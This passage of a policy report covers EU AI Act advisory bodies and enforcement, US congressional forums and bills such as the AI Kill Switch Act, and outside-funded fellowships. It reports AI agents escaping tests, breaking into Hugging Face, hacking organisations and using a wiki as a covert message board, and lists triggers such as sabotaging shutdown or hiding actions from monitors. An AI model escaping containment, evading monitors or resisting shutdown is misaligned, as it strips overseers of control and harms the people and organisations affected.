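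The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". If a simple majority of members agree, it can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the Commission should class it as a systemic-risk model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, test the model and require changes. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, but the AI Office can refuse.

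So far the panel has mostly advised. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and self-improving AI. Since then it has contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account for every case in which a model broke out of containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

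This result is modest but concrete, because a company can be fined for giving a false or misleading answer to such a request. Companies never faced that penalty when answering questions from the 2018 group. At its November meeting, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects, including one on loss of control. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work mention no qualified alert.

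The Commission has other sources of outside expertise besides the panel. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had "quietly hired" specialists to help it spot signs that models were evading human oversight, including METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate is also listed as a panel member, which is a little awkward because the panel is supposed to advise the office independently.

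### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum has a broader membership and weaker powers. The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, universities and civil society. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once. They write opinions when the Commission or the AI Board (a committee of member states) requests them. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report.

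The law requires the Advisory Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member on the Forum, doubts that it does. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. This shows that groups whose main purpose is to defend the public's rights are heavily outnumbered. It doesn't prove that companies have a majority, because the count leaves out academics at public universities, who are also non-commercial.

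ECNL has a better case on timing. The Commission took nine months to select the Forum's members after applications closed. The Forum therefore could not advise while the Commission worked on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI and the EU negotiated the "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Since then the Advisory Forum has mainly dealt with its own organisation. It first met on 19 June. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch and one from a Portuguese data company. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

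### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first real cases had occurred days before. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

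The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, from the legal news site Mondaq, dates them to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 companies received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

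The Commission's language became sharper in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models. OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before they confirmed it publicly (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

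The incidents have also exposed a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, whereas several of the break-ins happened during tests. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they do apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both positions). That reading makes sense for loss of control, since a rule that begins only at release would miss a model that escapes beforehand. But a court may not accept it, because the Act exempts research and development before release, although its duties for systemic-risk models also cover risks from developing them.

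OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions about the incidents on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined any model provider under the Act.

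## Closed meetings on AI in the US Congress, 2023–2026

In the autumn of 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the US Senate held nine private meetings on AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, called them AI Insight Forums. One dealt with catastrophic risk. A guest warned senators in writing that AI smarter than people would most likely cause human extinction unless researchers first learned how to make it safe. The policy roadmap that the organisers published in May 2024 does not contain the word "extinction".

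By late November 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI. House members had introduced several bills that July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test.

### Why Schumer wanted private forums

At a Senate hearing, members take turns questioning witnesses in public for a few minutes each. Schumer did not think this was enough for what he called a "moment of revolution". He wanted leading experts to talk to one another and look for agreement "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat reported. AI also involved the work of many committees, so no single one could have covered it.

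Schumer ran the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The forums ran from 13 September to 6 December and covered topics including innovation, jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

The forums had 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). Among the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities. Industry was the largest group, with about 41% of these guests.

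The mix of guests varied a lot from one forum to the next. About 60% of the guests at the first were well-known figures from technology companies, such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and more than 65 of the 100 senators attended. The 21 guests at the forum on national security included two civil liberties groups and one union, but most came from defence and technology. Union leaders had five of the 15 seats at the forum on jobs.

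The organisers kept out the press and the public, and at the first forum even senators could not ask questions. They published guest lists, some opening remarks, a paragraph on each meeting and written statements from most guests. The first forum had the largest audience of senators but left the thinnest record, because the roadmap links to no statements from it.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who was there, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Schumer had defended the guest list the day before as "balanced and diverse", pointing to the ethicists, unions and civil rights groups on it, according to Axios (2023). This defence of who attended does not answer Warren's complaint about who was kept out. The working group said it met in private because it wanted an "unvarnished discussion", which is much the same reason the European Commission gives for closing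 its expert groups.

### The forum on catastrophic risk

The eighth forum, on 6 December, had 17 guests. Seven worked for companies or investment firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The guests also included Yoshua Bengio, who later helped write the EU code of practice, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Both had signed a public letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Congressional staff filled the room, but Miller lists only two senators who joined the four hosts for any part of the forum.

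Schumer opened by giving each guest 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end in disaster. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a double-digit figure. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the risk to that of physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question, arguing that people will decide the outcome and so should not treat it like a weather forecast.

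Several guests said zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. The organisers' summary doesn't include individual answers, so outsiders cannot check his claim. Even if he was right, the overlap doesn't show that money shaped their opinions, since people who think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it.

The guests argued most about whether AGI should be the main worry. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, thought that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger dangers, and that tackling them now would help with the other dangers too.

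Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) argues in five pages that AI threatens humanity with extinction. He expected developers to build AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks, perhaps within a few years. He also expected progress to continue past the human level, because machines that catch up with people at a task, such as chess, usually overtake them permanently. Developers "grow" these systems by training them and do not understand how they work, he wrote, so they cannot ensure that a system has the goals they intend. A more capable system with different goals would be dangerous even if it were not hostile, just as people have driven many species to extinction while pursuing other aims.

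Bourgon said that the AI of 2023 posed no such threat. The weakest part of his argument is the step from "developers cannot control this" to extinction as the most likely result. Ignorance about a system makes a terrible outcome possible but does not show that it is probable. For that claim, Bourgon relied mainly on MIRI's judgement after more than a decade of research.

### What reached the roadmap

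Bourgon also made specific proposals, which can be compared with the 31-page roadmap.

| Bourgon's proposal | Nearest recommendation in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| A new office with the power to license frontier AI development | None |
| Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, with results going to the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Committees should work out when to require tests before release |
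| Power to stop development in a national security emergency | None |
| More public money for research on testing | Yes, including money for the institute |
| A register of advanced AI chips | Committees should look into security mechanisms built into chips |
| More money to enforce export controls on chips | Yes |
| An international coalition that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe | Agencies should have the authority to seek agreements on AI with allies |

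The senators accepted ideas that called for spending or further study, and left out those that would have let the government block a company's plans. Many other people also wanted more testing and tighter export controls, so the overlap does not prove that Bourgon persuaded anyone.

In their chapter on national security, the senators recognised "significant" uncertainty about AGI and encouraged committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy. They also wanted committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, taking account of short-, medium- and long-term risks. Their most drastic idea was to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear secrets. Classification would protect against theft, but it has little to do with loss of control.

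The senators' document gave AGI more room than the EU's expert group did in 2019, when the group moved its examples to a footnote. But the two documents have a similar weakness. The senators set out to list "areas of consensus", and they reported that guests at the eighth forum "varied substantially" in how worried they were about catastrophe. The guests mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration, so that was what the senators could recommend.

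The senators were much more definite about money, and wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from an earlier advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and every guest at the forum on innovation had endorsed it.

Little of the roadmap has become law. The law that matches it most clearly is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The senators had supported legislation on this subject without naming a bill. The CREATE AI Act, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act, which the senators named, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. That Congress also did not pass the emergency AI spending, and Congress has still not enacted the ideas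 about testing frontier AI before release.

### A stalling tactic?

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 responses to the roadmap. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, wrote that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" while companies dominated the process. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the senators acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about bias, even though civil rights groups had given them a great deal of evidence. Janet Haven, who runs the research group Data & Society and was a guest at the eighth forum, called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper".

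None of the 20 complained that the senators had neglected extinction or loss of control. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, complained that they had focused too much on "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". A senator reading these reactions would have had little reason to do more about long-term risk.

Schumer said in his defence that he had never planned one large bill. He called innovation his "North Star" and expected committees to turn the roadmap into separate laws (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The forums also educated some senators. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected the first one to be a "nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot. Chris Lewis of the campaign group Public Knowledge thought the roadmap had serious gaps but considered this education extremely important.

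It is hard to prove that the forums stalled legislation. Senate committees held AI hearings the day before the first forum and while the forums were under way, and nobody can say whether they would otherwise have passed anything. But the timetable was poor. Schumer said in late November 2023 that legislation was months away, and he and his colleagues didn't publish the roadmap until mid-May 2024. That left the committees less than eight months, interrupted by a general election, before every unfinished bill lapsed.

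### Evidence on company influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews about how AI companies influence US policy, held in January and February 2024, soon after the last forum. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, campaigners and funders, and four with European and British policy specialists. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who held the interviews, did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

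They showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
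| Status: deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that regulatory capture had already happened in American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count company influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether large companies would use strict rules to shut out competitors, the form of capture that guests at the eighth forum had debated.

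The numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much policy it changed. Showing the experts a list probably also raised the counts. The researchers are wrong that only Microsoft had two representatives at the first forum, since the organisers' list also has two each from Meta and Palantir.

Later research added evidence but did not settle the question. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted company tactics into 27 types and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate were among the most common, which fits the interviews. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news articles would be a poor way to do so because journalists rarely hear about quiet influence.

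*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 written public comments about AI that people and organisations had sent to ten federal agencies. After adjusting for length, it found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies swamp regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. It does not show whose comments the agencies followed. Researchers could do a similar count for the written statements from the Insight Forums, but not for briefings that leave no public documents.

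### The private sessions of April 2026

Congress held another series of low-profile sessions in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and other specialists to a roundtable. The meeting was quiet, but *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) quotes many of those present.

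Members raised subjects ranging from pornographic deepfakes to the war with Iran. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of Omaar's think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible limits in place.

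Later that month, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of how AI models manipulated into ignoring their safeguards could help someone carry out violent attacks. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called the demonstration "very scary" and wanted guardrails. His colleague Andy Ogles of Tennessee said that Congress was "light years behind".

In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered the companies' new models, the danger to critical infrastructure and Chinese efforts to copy American AI. Staff had few other ways to learn about models that were not on general sale, but the companies were describing the risks of their own products, and critics had no public record to check.

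The demonstration and the company briefings were about people misusing AI. Loss of control got the most attention at the roundtable, where a member raised it himself.

It is hard to find a bill that these sessions produced. On 27 April two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, but it mainly packaged more than 20 earlier proposals. On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long draft bill on AI, much of which was probably under way before April. The sessions may still have helped, since Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, had been holding private roundtables with AI executives and discussing this work with Obernolte.

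### The bills of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that an agent running on its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also reported a proposal by six House members from both parties to require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits.

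The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and bring in at least $500 million a year. Their operators would have to keep the ability to restrict or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after certain incidents. Those listed in Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or causing at least ten deaths through conduct nobody intended. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by having a company disable one capability. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

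These triggers are close to what Bourgon described to the Senate in 2023, and the power to shut a model down resembles one of the proposals the senators left out. Several AI safety groups backed the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. One was ControlAI, which also briefs British parliamentarians on extinction risk.

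The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The European Commission faces a similar argument about whether the AI Act covers models that escape before release.

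The incident sped Congress up far more than the private sessions did, but some of what followed had begun earlier. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, grew out of their June draft. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The incident gave members a reason to act that week and an example that any voter could understand. Members who had a draft ready were best placed to use it, and private conversations with experts are one way members get a draft ready.

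By mid-September, 11 bills based on the June draft had passed the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said he had yet to see "a serious AI bill" reach the floor. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee and ran into a dispute over whether it should override state laws. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but she had not yet published the legal text.

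On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, whose members had found the April demonstration frightening. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats, who will then control the chamber's agenda, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

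## Outside-funded fellows and seconded staff in the US government

By October 2023, three of the four senators who ran the private forums on AI had fellows working in their offices, paid by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon was about a year old, and most of its money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that had long worried about AI causing human extinction. Critics thought a few rich donors were buying influence over America's first AI laws. Horizon answered that Congress badly needs technical staff, and that the host offices decide what fellows do.

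### How a Horizon fellowship works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for fellows to start in summer 2027. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. They need to know a lot about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, but they don't need policy experience. Those selected train online part-time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo.

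In April and May the fellows look for a host office or think tank, and nearly all of them find one. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, but the fellows choose where to apply and the hosts choose whom to take. Horizon therefore controls who is in the pool but not which senator gets which fellow.

Horizon pays fellows $130,000 a year and senior fellows, who typically have 12 or more years of experience, at least $190,000. Both serve for a year and may be able to renew. Junior fellows get $78,000 a year, serve for six months and can work only in think tanks. The host directs and supervises their work.

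Horizon lets the fellow and the host choose the subject. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that one fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test programme, and others had worked on checking AI tools for unfairness and on biotechnology research in Russia. Much of this work has little to do with long-term AI risk.

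### Growth and money

Horizon's fellowship began in 2022 as a trial that Open Philanthropy paid for. By 2026 it had more than 100 current and former fellows, and fellows' base salary had risen by $25,000 since 2023. That summer Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security, according to Opportunity Desk.

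Grantable, a website that compiles US tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. About 40% came from an Open Philanthropy fund and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main backers. These two funders were probably Horizon's only source of income in 2022, because Horizon's filing for that year shows revenue of $11,937,990, exactly the sum of their two grants.

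Nearly 60% of the total came through donor-advised funds, which pass on money at a donor's suggestion and don't have to name the donor publicly, so outsiders can't tell how far Horizon has found new backers. Horizon has a policy of refusing donors who want particular policy outcomes, and says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. At the end of 2024 it had $20 million in assets, almost four times what it had spent that year.

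Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. "Policy" can include think tanks, so the figure doesn't show how many work for the government. These careers could still matter more than the fellowships, since an official who stays ten years will handle many more decisions than a one-year fellow.

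### Politico's investigation

The public argument about Horizon began in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who ran the forums with Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted to require companies to have a licence for advanced AI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees important for AI. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside the first forum.

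Open Philanthropy and Horizon both said they did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that invited candidates who shared the organization's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Such an invitation affects who applies, even if nobody screens the applications.

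Politico also described a much larger network. Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated by email a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was not final and that funders had no influence on its recommendations. The email is the article's clearest evidence of someone in the network pressing Congress for a specific policy, but Alstott was not a Horizon fellow.

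Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. Stretton thought fellows should not draft laws or brief members on subjects where their backers might gain. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety research and gave Open Philanthropy no shares in OpenAI. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

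Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals, which would not need to follow them. Critics replied that only large companies could afford a licence. Both could be right, since a licence might be expensive for Anthropic and still keep new competitors out.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted only full disclosure of who funded the fellows. His is the most practical of the criticisms. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, but a constituent would have needed to know a lot about philanthropy to trace one to Moskovitz.

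### Fellows with technology company money

Two months later, Politico reported on a different programme with a more direct link to industry. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money for six AI fellows in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, ran the programme. Heinrich and Rounds each took one of these fellows as well as one from Horizon.

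The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Over dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that its next class of fellows would arrive too late to advise Congress on AI. Mundie then asked friends at the companies for money, and the fellows were in place by October. AAAS and the companies said the donors had no say in who was chosen or where they went. Stretton asked how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

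Horizon gave the AAAS programme $150,000. It has also given $240,000 to TechCongress, an older fellowship, according to the grants database Impala. The three programmes have quite different rules about money.

| Fellowship | Who pays | Size | Company money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Foundations and private donors, at first mainly Open Philanthropy | More than 100 current and former fellows by 2026 | Says it takes none |
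| TechCongress | Foundations such as Knight and Ford; its first backer was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn | 140 fellows placed by February 2026 | Stopped taking it around 2021 |
| AAAS rapid response group | Five technology companies, foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Six fellows in 2023 | About 35%, with no say over selection or placement |

Travis Moore worked for a Democratic congressman before he founded TechCongress. He once had so little help with a cybersecurity bill that he took his questions to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Moore argues that fellows who understand technology make it easier for Congress to stand up to companies. He is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI.

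Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. According to Moore's figures, two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third can. Kosar told Transformer in 2026 that these fellowships were broadly positive but that Congress could hire the experts itself. Zwetsloot also hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary.

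### What fellows have changed

Politico and later reporters showed where fellows worked and who paid them. They did not show that a Horizon fellow changed a particular bill.

Fellows do work on policy. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes one TechCongress fellow who helped write a congressional report on competition in digital markets and another who worked on renewing a research programme for small businesses. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's own profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee says she supported export controls. Effective altruism is a movement, closely associated with Open Philanthropy, that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, but so do many national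 security hawks outside the movement.

In November 2025, the Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One of the Republicans hosting a fellow was Jim Banks of Indiana, who had introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. The Examiner asked whether Banks's fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer, which isn't evidence either way.

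AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, goes further in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It notes that Open Philanthropy's programme placed a fellow with Heinrich in 2022 and that Schumer later picked Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI, and says that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". These events show that a fellow worked for an important senator. But Heinrich had helped to found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so his interest in the subject predated the fellowship, and a programme that wants to place people in AI policy will naturally approach senators who already work on it.

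The Senate's AI roadmap is a better test of the fellows' influence. Three of the four senators who wrote it had Horizon fellows, and critics in 2023 had expected the network to push for licensing, but the roadmap left licensing out. Fellows may have helped with its milder requests on AGI and testing, though those had many other supporters.

### Secondment and company staff in the executive branch

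Federal agencies can also borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A university, a state or local government, or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee for up to two years, and the loan may be extended for two more. The agency and the lender agree on how to split the salary, and either can pay all of it. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act.

Politico and the Washington Examiner both wrote that the Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress, but this looks like a mistake. The Act's list of eligible bodies is mainly executive agencies, plus a few parts of the legislative branch such as the Library of Congress. It does not include the offices of senators and representatives, which take fellows under each chamber's rules.

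The main criminal law on conflicts of interest covers the executive branch but not congressional staff. It bars people on loan to an agency from taking part in matters that would affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. These matters include rules aimed at a single industry, but not broad policies that affect many different groups. Because the law covers only financial interests, a fellow paid by a donor who wants strict AI rules but would not profit from them has no conflict under it.

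Company executives enter government by other routes. In June 2025 the Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers in its reserve. Others become special government employees, who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their outside jobs.

David Sacks, President Trump's first AI and crypto "czar", was a special government employee. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, lists investments by his firm, Craft Ventures, in the AI coding company Replit and the defence contractor Anduril. The conflict-of-interest law applies to special government employees, but officials can waive it in writing, and the White House gave Sacks waivers covering AI and crypto. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which is writing the White House's report on AI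 risk.

A senior official with investments in AI can influence policy much more than a fellow on a one-year contract can. Democrats who will take over Congress in January have promised to investigate ties between the White House and industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Does long-term risk crowd out present harms?

Critics of Horizon worried about what its fellows would talk about. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from biased systems, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI only "one shot" before moving on. If so, time spent on extinction would leave Congress less time to help people whom AI was already harming.

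Sacks attacked the same donors as Raji and Venkatasubramanian but agreed with them on little else. He blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruists (Roytburg, 2025, in Fortune). Raji and Venkatasubramanian were on the opposite side from him and wanted more regulation of today's AI.

Müller and Spielkamp give the fullest version of the critics' case. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They make four main points:

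- People who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to make it safe, when they should first ask whether anyone should build it.
- If you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present harm. But the 1% is someone's opinion, because nobody has watched a thousand civilisations build superintelligence and counted the survivors.
- Everybody opposes extinction, so the subject seems neutral. Rights and dignity are hard to put into the sum, so they drop out of it.
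- Worrying about the distant future suits AI companies because it costs them nothing today.

The first point doesn't apply to many of the people who warn about extinction. Malo Bourgon, for example, wanted countries to hold off on building smarter-than-human AI.

The second point is a good objection to some longtermist arguments, but the case for worrying about extinction does not depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive means about 80 million expected deaths. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of "AI doomsday", makes the related argument that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. Müller and Spielkamp are right that the probability is a guess, but that is a reason to distrust a precise figure, not to treat the risk as zero.

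The third point is harder to answer. Someone who thinks rights should not be traded against other benefits will not be persuaded by a larger number. But a government can protect people from discrimination and also require safety tests, and the two usually don't conflict.

The fourth point looks weaker than it did, now that AI safety groups are backing the Kill Switch Act and its heavy daily fines.

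*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed in content but not in tone.

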